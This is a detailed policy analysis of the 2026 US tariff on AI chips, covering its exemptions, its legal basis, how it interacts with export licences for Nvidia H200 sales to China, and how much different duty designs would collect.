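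The data centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling need about as much again, so 100 megawatts would run roughly 70,000 of them. The definition matches one in Trump's July 2025 order on faster permits for data centres, which concerned new construction. It is harder to apply to imports, because chips can also go into existing sites. If a company puts H200s into a 300-megawatt site that opened in 2023, the importer has to decide whether the site still "requires" new load, and the proclamation does not say from what date load counts as new.

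The startup exemption can cover companies well past the startup stage. The proclamation borrows the definition of an "emerging growth company" from American securities law, which can include companies with annual revenue of up to $1.235 billion. A private company does not lose the status because of its age alone. Companies generally lose it if they pass the revenue limit, issue more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years, or reach the fifth anniversary of their stock market listing.

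The research and development exemption has the loosest definition. It includes the systematic use of knowledge to produce "useful materials, devices, services or methods", which could describe much of what a company does when it trains or adapts an AI model. The proclamation limits the exemption to research "involving these chips", but that phrase could mean research on the chips or research that uses them. If CBP accepted the second reading, few American buyers would need any other exemption.

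Under these definitions, few domestic buyers owe the duty, which falls mainly on chips that are imported into the United States and then re-exported. Trump's stated aim was to reduce dependence on imported chips, but a company that imports 70,000 H200s for a new American data centre pays no duty, though it depends on foreign production as much as any buyer.

### Five shipments

| Shipment | Customs code | In a band? | Additional code | Duty |
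|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers for a new 300 MW AI data centre | 8471.50 | Yes | 9903.79.03 | 0 |
| H200 servers for a 5 MW commercial data centre | 8471.50 | Yes | 9903.79.01, unless another exemption applies | 25% |
| MI325X baseboards for a startup | 8471.80 | Yes | 9903.79.06 | 0 |
| Blackwell or Rubin servers for any buyer | 8471.50 | No | 9903.79.02 | 0 |
| Loose HBM stacks from Korea | 8542.32 | Not applicable | None under this duty | 0 |

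The first two shipments contain the same product. A 5-megawatt data centre could run about 3,500 H200s. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, its operator would owe at least $26 million, and more if the rest of each server were counted. The large operator would owe nothing on at least 20 times as many chips. The smaller one would also be exempt if it were a startup, a government agency or a research laboratory, so the buyers most exposed are established companies that run commercial services on modest clusters. Cloud companies that rent computing power to such customers would also owe the duty unless their sites were large enough. The trade association CCIA, which represents large technology companies, wants the government to drop the 100-megawatt limit (*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers*, 2026).

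The MI325X in the startup's case falls within the second band, so the startup needs the exemption to avoid the duty. But the phrase "use by startups" is ambiguous. If a startup buys the boards and runs its own models on them, its claim is straightforward. If a large cloud company buys them and rents them to startups, it is unclear whose use counts. The proclamation defines the kind of company but not how long its use must last, so it is also unclear whether boards that serve a startup in March and a bank in September qualify.

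Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, are above the bands, so the importer uses 9903.79.02 regardless of who the buyer is or how the chips will be used. An importer owes nothing on a Blackwell server for a 5-megawatt data centre but owes 25 percent on an older, slower H200 server for the same building. The duty therefore gives small operators a modest incentive to buy newer hardware, if they can get it.

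Loose HBM stacks fail both tests, because the code for memory chips is not among the three covered codes and a memory stack is not a logic chip. The importer does not need the code for goods outside the bands either, since it applies only under the three computer codes. Two other duties would apply to Chinese HBM if CXMT ever sold it in the United States, because they depend on where a chip comes from and the codes in the customs brokers' notice include memory. Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026) describes the first, a 50 percent duty on semiconductors from China that dates from a dispute over forced technology transfer. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) added the second in December 2025 and set it at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate USTR has not yet announced.

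### Why current server imports pay nothing

Press reports commonly say that the data centre exemption has kept the duty from affecting the AI boom. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, called it the reason that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" the duty. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, described the performance bands correctly but also said the exemption had kept the tariff from affecting the AI build-out.

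This is mostly wrong, because an importer needs an exempt use only if the goods are inside a band. Pegatron's GB300 NVL72 rack uses Blackwell accelerators, which are above the bands, so it would not owe the duty even without any exemptions. The processing-unit figures also include ordinary servers without accelerators, which are far below the bands. Only servers with H200s, MI325Xs or other chips inside a band depend on the exemption.

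The exemption has surely spared some imports, since American data centres also buy H200s. Importers' second codes would show how many, because goods that needed the exemption entered under 9903.79.03 and goods that did not entered under 9903.79.02. Without that breakdown, the $143.2 billion shows how much the duty missed but not which provision was responsible.

Removing the data centre exemption alone would tax only a few older products. To tax the servers that American companies are now buying, Trump would have to raise or remove the upper limits of the bands. CCIA estimates that a tariff would put about $180 billion a year of investment and output at risk, but it assumes a 25 percent charge on semiconductors and servers generally, which is much wider than the tariff that removing the exemption would create.

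### The legal basis after the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026, five weeks after the chip duty took effect, the Supreme Court struck down a larger set of Trump's tariffs. He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026), they included a baseline of 10 percent on imports from all trading partners and rates of up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs.

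The ruling did not affect the chip duty because Trump had imposed it under a different law, Section 232. The Court had upheld presidential fees on imported oil under that section in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976). The 2026 majority left that precedent in place and distinguished it, as Mandate's *Docket 24-1287* summarises, because Section 232 refers explicitly to duties and gives the president broader discretion. IEEPA refers only to a power to "regulate" importation. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the decision might not constrain presidents much, since "numerous other federal statutes" could justify most of the same tariffs. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) quotes the passage as a forecast of what the government has since done.

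The ruling did not lower the duties importers owed on taxable H200s either, because Trump had already exempted goods subject to the chip duty from the "reciprocal" tariffs under IEEPA.

Section 232 requires less proof than other trade laws. White & Case notes that the government does not have to show that a foreign country broke trade rules or that imports injured an American industry. Commerce's finding already covers all semiconductors, the equipment that makes them and the products derived from them, so a broader tariff would need a new proclamation but probably not a new investigation. Trump's January proclamation also relies on a provision of Section 232 that allows him to take further action if negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days. That period ended on 13 July 2026.

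The weaker point is how well the remedy fits the finding. Commerce found that the country's dependence on foreign chips threatens national security, but Trump's duty does not apply to most of the imports that create that dependence. The proclamation addresses this by describing AI chip imports as a threat only when they do not help to build the American technology supply chain. The *Algonquin* decision suggests that a court would defer to the president on national security, and a court that did so would be unlikely to demand a closer fit.

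### The July 2026 review

The proclamation set a date for reconsidering the data centre exemption. Clause 9 gave the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, until 1 July 2026 to update the president on the market for chips used in American data centres, so that Trump could decide whether to modify the tariff. Stan reported on 27 August that Commerce had not published the review. The clause does not require publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when Lutnick delivered it. On 23 October, CCIA still described the exemption as under review.

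Clause 9 is broader than Stan's account, which presents the review as deciding whether the exemption survives. Trump could respond by moving the bands, adding customs codes or changing the rate, and any of these could matter more than the exemption. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that officials were considering a wider tariff and might scrap the January exemptions at the same time. Together, these changes would cover Blackwell and Rubin servers. By early December Trump had done neither, and data centre operators were ordering equipment for 2027 without knowing what duty would apply.

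### The Section 301 proposal of November 2026

The government's other route to new tariffs is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign trade practices. USTR has used it to replace the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down. In March, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) opened investigations into 16 economies that the agency suspected of keeping more factory capacity than their markets justify. USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 of them on 25 November, but not yet against Mexico or Norway. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists proposed rates of up to 15 percent for Taiwan and Korea, which could rise to 25 percent if USTR decides they have not kept their trade commitments. The proposed rate for Vietnam is up to 35 percent.

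The proposal largely exempts chips and servers, which are on its exemption list along with storage, according to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, gave a consistent account, telling reporters that the American investigations mainly affect farm and industrial goods that make up just over 20 percent of the island's exports to the United States, as ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026) reports.

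The exemption is surprising because semiconductors are part of USTR's case. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) lists them among the sectors behind the findings against Taiwan, Korea, Japan, Singapore and China. But USTR proposes tariffs on nearly all of an economy's goods, whichever sectors it studied, and then exempts products for separate reasons, including that a tariff could disrupt the whole economy and that American producers cannot supply enough. Both reasons apply to Korean memory and Taiwanese accelerators.

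USTR's notices exempt goods in two ways. The first exemption covers articles already subject to Section 232 tariffs, including "semiconductor articles". Proclamation 11002 uses that term for goods inside the performance bands, so if USTR uses the same definition, a Blackwell server does not qualify. It is exempt under the second exemption, a list of customs codes in an annex to each notice. USTR has asked for comments on which products to keep on those lists, so it could still remove servers from them. If Trump extended the Section 232 duty to servers, they would presumably fall under the first exemption and would not face both tariffs.

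A rack like Pegatron's needs the same protection, even though USTR has made no finding against Mexico. CBP treats the rack as Taiwanese, so the Taiwan notice would apply and the importer would rely on that notice's annex.

China is treated differently because the notice covering it has no exemption for goods covered by Section 232. Mint reports that Chinese technology products would face an additional duty of up to 10 percent. For chips, this would be added to the existing 50 percent duty. The effect on American data centres would be small, because few of their servers now come from China.

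Nothing in the proposal has taken effect. Written comments and requests to testify are due on 5 January 2027, and the USTR hearing is on 25 January. The deadline for final action is 11 March, a year after the investigations began. Tariffs usually start within 30 days of a decision, but USTR can sometimes take up to six months. According to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a report from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News, the Taiwanese chip industry regards the broader Section 232 tariff as the next and harder test. That tariff has no hearing date or deadline, and Trump could impose it by proclamation at any time.

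## How the duty and the export licence combine on sales to China

On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. He wrote on social media that the money "will be paid to the United States" (Roll Call, 2026). The plan took effect on 15 January 2026 through a BIS rule that made licences for such sales possible and a 25 percent import duty. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out that the proclamation that imposed the duty draws no explicit connection to the rule. But the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes the proclamation as implementing the 25 percent fee.

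### One H200 from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) all but rules out flying a finished H200 board directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS considers applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and still presumes denial for shipments to China from anywhere else. The rule also requires an independent laboratory inside US customs territory to test a sample of every shipment.

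The board therefore flies to the United States first, and the importer has to declare its intended use. Every exempt use takes place in the United States, so a chip bound for Shenzhen doesn't qualify. The law firm WSGR confirms that chips exported after American testing have no exemption. On a chip worth $30,000, the importer pays $7,500 in duty.

The laboratory then checks that the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the licence application. Once BIS has the laboratory's certificate, the exporter can ship under the licence. The importer gets none of the $7,500 back, though drawback ordinarily returns 99 percent of the duty on re-exported goods.

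The words "customs territory" affect the duty as well as the testing. Goods in a foreign trade zone count as outside that territory for duty purposes, and an importer who exports them straight from the zone ordinarily owes no duty. If a laboratory could test H200s inside a zone, the chips could reach China without formally entering the United States. National Law Review notes that the duty applies at "entry for consumption", the formal step that brings goods into the American market, and the testing requirement in effect forces importers to take that step.

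Importers may still be able to avoid the duty through Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, whose special provisions include one for goods that enter temporarily under bond for testing. The Federal Register text of the proclamation lets importers of taxed chips use that chapter on its usual terms, and WSGR says that some of these entries may avoid the duty. However, the temporary provision excludes goods imported for sale, and CBP could reasonably apply that exclusion to chips already promised to a Chinese customer.

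### The conditions for a licence

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, while Blackwell exceeds both limits. According to the rule's introduction, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

The export licence limits are ceilings, whereas the duty applies only within two narrow bands. The H100 falls outside those bands but still qualifies for case-by-case review, so Nvidia could send H100s to China through an American laboratory and owe no duty. The same is true of AMD's MI300X. Trump's 25 percent duty therefore applies to only two products rather than to licensed sales in general.

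The volume cap limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to 50 percent of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single chip model, this allows one chip for China for every two sold in the United States. Licensing 880,000 H200s would require American sales of about 1.76 million. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The cap also stops growing when American customers move on to newer products, as they have been doing.

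Applicants must also certify or document the following:

- The exports will not delay any American order for the applicant's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and barred parties will not get remote access to them.
- The buyer has described how it screens its own customers and how it physically secures the chips.
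- BIS has a list of the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass model weights trained on the chips (the numbers a model learns in training) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

The supply condition is the hardest to meet literally. TSMC makes the H200 on a process in the 5/4-nanometre family, which also produces Blackwell, and those lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. An exporter could sell from stock, but a newly made H200 uses wafers that could have become Blackwell dies. The condition on capacity mentions only foundries. The promise not to delay American orders indirectly covers HBM and advanced packaging, the two inputs that limited accelerator output in 2025.

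Several of the other conditions depend on what a Chinese buyer tells Nvidia or AMD. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant facts by any method it thinks appropriate, but it does not commit to inspecting the data centres.

Press accounts sometimes add the 25 percent payment to this list. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, for instance, describes it as a requirement of the BIS rule. The rule mentions no payment, and that omission is central to the government's legal position.

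### The 15 percent share of August 2025

The government had tried a more direct method five months earlier. In July 2025 it began to license sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308. He defended the sales by calling the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025).

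No legal instrument established the arrangement. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China in the quarter it was reporting, though a few Chinese customers already had licences.

Two laws were obstacles to such a regulation. Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. Reason (2025), citing a Barron's report on that ban, concluded that the deal looked plainly unconstitutional but might technically survive legal scrutiny.

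In another Reason (2025) article, the law professor Ilya Somin rejected two defences of the revenue share. He argued that it is not a valid user fee, because the Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters such fees only as payment for services or facilities, and a share of sales revenue pays for neither. He also rejected the argument that the companies had agreed to pay, because the executive cannot acquire a power to tax by making a deal. *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) supports the first point. The Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because the government had based it on the cargo's value, which bore no fair relation to the exporter's use of the harbour. A percentage of Nvidia's revenue also depends on the value of the sales rather than on the company's use of government services.

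The statutory objection is weaker. The Act bars fees for submitting, processing or considering an application, and the government could argue that a share of later sales is not such a fee. But the ban would then have little purpose, since an agency could always collect after approval.

### Whether the import duty is an export tax

The January duty is structured as an import duty. CBP collects it when the chip enters the United States, under a statute that authorises such duties, and the importer owes it even if the chip never leaves. *AI Chips for China*, from heise online, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, explained this design as a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

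Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, calls the duty an export tax in substance. The United States has no factory making the H200 or the MI325X that a tariff could protect, the same chips enter untaxed for domestic data centres, and the government's own licensing rule routes chips bound for China through American customs. The Axios report *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* likewise called the duty largely a condition for selling to China. Dong's *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) treats the August and January charges as one continuing attempt to tax exports without authority from Congress.

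An established company that imports H200 servers for a 5-megawatt commercial data centre in Ohio owes the same 25 percent duty, so Global Trade Alert overstates its case when it says the duty applies specifically to chips on their way to China. The duty's application to chips that stay in the United States is the government's best argument, because the Supreme Court has long allowed general taxes that happen to fall on goods made for export. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), it upheld a tax on cheese made for foreign buyers because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind, wherever it was sold.

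The best argument against the duty comes from *United States v. IBM* (1996), in which the Court held that the government may not tax goods already in the course of export, even through a general tax. An H200 that lands in California for testing, with a buyer in Shenzhen named on its paperwork, is arguably already being exported. A court that considers the duty alone will see an import tax with some exemptions, but one that also considers the licensing rule will see a tax on a stop that the government requires every licensed chip for China to make. The exemptions favour the second view because they remove most domestic buyers and leave exporters as the main payers. A wider tariff on all chips would make the charge on China sales easier to defend, since the charge would look more like part of a general tax.

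It is less clear who would sue. The companies that pay the duty wanted the sales, and Nvidia publicly welcomed the January policy. Somin predicted in a Cato Institute article that the August deal might not face a challenge soon. Dong argues that both companies and states could sue.

### Approvals, shipments and Beijing's limits

Very few chips took this route in the first half of 2026. A Commerce official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy, but none had received a chip, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified on 14 July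 that shipments had begun but were "very few".

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licence figures public in November under a power in the Export Control Reform Act. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell across 21 applications, or about 26 percent, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. BIS kept approving sales after May, so 879,868 is not the final total.

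BIS approved all the chips sought by Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000), but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 sought by Alibaba. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stresses that BIS approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. These four buyers account for 31 percent of the approved chips, but only Tencent, with 17 percent, was on the list throughout. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew them, and relisted them in June, after the approvals. The committee also says that Nvidia proposed to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

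Nvidia described its deliveries as "limited shipments" that BIS had authorised. According to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, the company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Kress said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping. Kress gave no reason. The licensed sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

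China's own government limited sales more tightly than BIS did. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that Beijing had refused large-scale imports but let several big internet companies take about 10,000 H200s each. An earlier report said that Beijing would probably allow fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and that companies were expected to prefer Chinese processors for running them. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence.

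Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, while Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China over two quarters come to at most about $3.5 billion. Some of the chips may have come through other sellers, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold. The estimate could also be too high, since it rests on two unnamed people.

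### What the duty would yield

The table applies the 25 percent tariff to several volumes of chips, at an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip. It assumes that all the chips fall within the tariff's bands.

| Volume | Value of chips | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October, about 80,000 chips | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Beijing's reported ceiling, 200,000 chips | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
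| BIS approvals to 11 May, 879,868 chips | $26.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Chips requested, 3.4 million | $102 billion | $25.5 billion |

The licensing decision and Beijing's limits affect revenue far more than the rate does. Raising the rate from 15 to 25 percent increases revenue by two-thirds at any given sales volume, whereas approved sales are more than ten times the sales Nvidia reported for its best quarter.

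All these figures may be too high, because the August deal was a share of revenue and the January duty is a share of customs value. When a company imports goods from its manufacturer, customs value is ordinarily what it paid the manufacturer, which can be far less than the price it charges its customer. If Nvidia could declare an H200 at $10,000 and sell it for $30,000, the duty would be $2,500, or about 8 percent of the sale, and the $0.6 billion in the first row would fall to $0.2 billion. How CBP values these chips depends on which sale counts as the sale for export to the United States, and the contracts that would settle this are not public.

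### A cap on quantity and a price on harm

A licence limits how many chips China gets, while a duty raises the price of each chip and lets buyers decide how many to buy. A government that knew exactly what Chinese buyers would pay could reach the same number of chips with either one. In his 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which instrument does better when the government does not know this.

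Weitzman's argument, applied to chip exports, runs as follows. Each additional chip sold is worth a little less to the seller's country than the one before, and *v* is the rate at which that value falls. Each additional chip also does a little more harm to security, and *h* is the rate at which harm per chip rises. The government has to choose its cap or its duty before it learns how strong demand will be, and σ² is the variance of that unknown. The expected advantage of the duty over the cap is then

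Δ = σ² (v − h) / 2v²

The duty is better than the cap when *v* exceeds *h* and worse when *h* exceeds *v*. With a duty, a surge in demand raises exports, which does little damage if every chip is about equally harmful. If harm rises steeply with volume, the extra exports do much more damage, and a fixed cap prevents them.

In a made-up example, each additional 100,000 chips lowers the value of a further chip by $2,000 and raises its harm by $6,000. Demand then jumps, so buyers will pay $10,000 more per chip than the government expected. Exports rise by 500,000 chips under a duty and stay the same under a cap. The best increase would be 125,000, so the duty overshoots by 375,000 and the cap falls short by 125,000. Because losses grow with the square of the error, the loss under the duty is nine times as large.

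How steeply harm rises with sales depends on what the chips do. Chips that bring a Chinese company up to the scale needed to train a leading AI model may do much more harm than those sold before them, which favours a cap. Chips that run online shops' recommendation systems probably add harm at a steady rate, if at all, which favours a duty. Harm could also level off once Chinese companies have enough computing power from Huawei and others, and then neither a cap nor a duty would achieve much.

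A second reason to favour the cap is that uncertainty about the harm from AI chip exports is probably related to uncertainty about demand. In Weitzman's basic case, uncertainty about harm does not affect the choice between a duty and a cap if the two are unrelated. But a breakthrough that made accelerators more valuable to Alibaba would also make them more valuable to the Chinese military. Under a duty, exports would then rise with demand just when the government most wanted to prevent an increase.

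| | Licence with a cap | Import duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the government sets | Number of chips, and who may buy them | Price added to each chip |
| What happens if demand jumps | Price rises, quantity stays | Quantity rises |
| Who gains from scarcity | Sellers and intermediaries | Partly the government |
| Can it distinguish between buyers? | Yes | Not by nationality or military ties |

The last row may matter more than Weitzman's comparison. An H200 sold to BYD and one sold to an army laboratory cost the same and owe the same duty, but the harm is very different. Weitzman's model treats all units alike. Licensing lets the government refuse one buyer and approve another, which neither a duty nor a simple cap can do.

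Prices in late 2026 suggest that a 25 percent duty hardly restrains demand. One of Reuters' sources said that an unofficial seller on the mainland was offering an eight-chip H200 server for about $900,000 at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. The price per chip rose by about $75,000, far more than a duty of $7,500. This is a single quote from an unofficial market, but even a price half as high would support the conclusion. The two governments' limits on quantity created the scarcity behind these prices, and most of the gain went to whoever held the chips.

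The duty is also badly designed as a price on harm. Such a price would rise with computing power, but the H100 owes nothing.

### Whether the money gives a reason to approve

Critics of both charges fear that a government that earns money from exports will find reasons to permit them. A former export control official told reporters that the August deal seemed like "bribery or blackmail, or both". The Tax Policy Center warned that the deal could be bad for national security and the economy. The sequence in 2025 looks suspicious because the government stopped H20 sales on security grounds in April, then allowed sales of the same chip in August in return for a payment.

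Another possible explanation for this sequence is that Trump relaxed the controls to get a deal with China and added the payment afterwards to make the decision easier to defend at home. The United States and China were negotiating over trade throughout this period, and the permission for the H200 followed those talks.

Based on the licence records, BIS does not seem to have been trying to maximise revenue. It turned away or left undecided sales that would have brought in about $19 billion in duty at $30,000 a chip. The administration also refused Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips, which cost more. In November the Treasury, which receives the money, pushed for the rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling. Revenue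 may still have had some influence. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review, and a payment can weaken a review even if the agency does not approve every request.

The case for licensed sales does not depend on the revenue. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay dependent on them, while Huawei loses customers and the income to improve its own chips. Nvidia made the same case more bluntly, accusing its critics of helping foreign competitors. Beijing's behaviour lends this some support. It has left H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies pay three times the old price for them, which it would have little reason to do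 if it saw no risk of dependence.

Matt Pottinger, Trump's former adviser on Asia, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track" and that the sales would hurt the United States in AI. The memory inside the chips is the strongest evidence for this view. An H200 carries six HBM stacks and an MI325X eight, so the 879,868 approved chips would contain at least 5.2 million stacks, more than twice the two million that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. These stacks are also already attached to better processors than Huawei can make. BIS's approvals therefore worked against its own ban on loose HBM.

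## What each kind of duty would catch

A tariff on HBM shipped separately would miss memory already installed in other hardware, just as the export ban does not cover memory inside a licensed accelerator. Nearly all the HBM in American data centres enters the country inside an accelerator, a board or a server, so importers rarely have a separate memory stack to declare. The revenue from a duty on AI hardware depends at least as much on which article the government taxes as on the rate.

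The government could tax this hardware in three ways. A finished-chip duty is a percentage of the full value of an accelerator, or of the board or server that carries it. Trump's January 2026 duty is of this kind but covers only two performance bands. A part duty applies to chips and HBM stacks imported as separate articles. A content duty applies to the value of the chips inside any imported product, such as a server, car or washing machine. Many sources call the content duty a "component tariff", though that term could equally describe a part duty.

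### What each duty would apply to

The table shows the taxable value of four kinds of import under each design, assuming no performance bands, exemptions or quotas.

| Import | Finished-chip duty | Part duty | Content duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks for an American packaging plant | Nothing | Full price of the stacks | Nothing, unless paired with a part duty |
| Server with eight accelerators | Full value of the server | Nothing | Value of the chips inside |
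| Laptop, game console or car | Nothing | Nothing | Value of the chips inside |
| American-made chip returning from a packaging plant in Malaysia | Nothing, unless it is an accelerator | Full price of the packaged chip | Nothing, unless paired with a part duty |

CBP would collect a finished-chip duty once, when the accelerator enters the United States, usually inside a server from Taiwan or Mexico. The duty would not apply to ordinary servers, phones and cars, which contain most of the world's chips by number but no accelerators.

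A part duty is the easiest to administer, because a loose chip already has its own customs code, invoice and origin. But it applies only to chips imported for installation in the United States. If a factory in Mexico or Vietnam installs the chip first, the importer declares a server or a phone and owes no part duty.

A content duty would cover the full value of the chips in a product and leave out the rest, such as casings, screens and assembly. CBP would have to collect it at every port where electronics arrive. The duty requires a figure for the chips' value, which the invoice for a car does not give, and the main practical doubt is whether CBP could check that figure.

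None of these duties applies to computing done abroad. An American company that trains a model in a Canadian data centre brings the result home as data, which is not a taxable good. Stan points out that a tariff on assembled servers would do more to change where companies build than a tariff on accelerators alone.

### One server at 25 percent

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell accelerator, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. HBM accounts for $2,900 of that, packaging for $1,100 and the two logic dies for $900. About $1,000 more covers dies and memory lost when packages fail testing. That leaves roughly $500 for the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and final tests.

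Epoch AI based these figures on public reports and analysts' estimates, and used ranges for uncertain inputs. For example, it put HBM at $14 to $17 per gigabyte and assumed that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass. Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, and the calculation below uses $35,000.

Server prices are harder to find. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026*, a vendor's rough guide, covers the B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory. It puts one B300 at $45,000 to $60,000 and a server with eight of them at $400,000 to $500,000 or more. At the midpoints, the server costs about 7 percent more than its eight B300s. Applying the same ratio to eight B200s gives a server price of $300,000.

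That price is probably too low, because it leaves only $20,000 for everything except the accelerators. Supermicro's SYS-822GS-NB3RT-01-G2, a server with eight B300s, also contains two general-purpose processors and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip tariffs.

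EMSNow's *Powering AI*, which summarises a report by Deloitte and the American chip industry's trade association, says that an AI rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips, which make up over 95 percent of the value of its contents. Taking 95 percent of $300,000 puts the server's chip content at $285,000.

| Tax base | Value in one server | Duty at 25% | Duty as a share of server price |
|---|---|---|---|
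| HBM, at what Nvidia pays for it | $23,200 | $5,800 | 1.9% |
| HBM and logic dies, at what Nvidia pays | $30,400 | $7,600 | 2.5% |
| Full production cost of the accelerators | $51,200 | $12,800 | 4.3% |
| Accelerators, at Nvidia's selling price | $280,000 | $70,000 | 23.3% |
| All chips, at selling prices | $285,000 | $71,250 | 23.8% |
| Whole server | $300,000 | $75,000 | 25% |

A 25 percent duty on the HBM in one accelerator comes to $725, while the same rate on the whole accelerator comes to $8,750. The government would need a rate of about 300 percent to collect $8,750 from the memory alone.

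Most of the difference is a tax on Nvidia's margin. About $7,150 of the $8,750 falls on the gap between what Nvidia pays its suppliers and what it charges its customers. That gap is not all profit, since it also covers research, software and sales. A part duty also taxes some profit, because the $2,900 Nvidia pays for HBM includes the memory maker's margin, but it does not tax Nvidia's margin.

The result does not depend much on the assumed prices. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips on boards and in compute trays, probably at lower margins than the 80 percent implied by a price of $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia earned its company-wide margin of about 73 percent, a B200 would sell for about $23,700 and the finished-chip duty would be about $5,900, still eight times the duty on its memory. Doubling the price of HBM would raise the memory duty only to $1,450.

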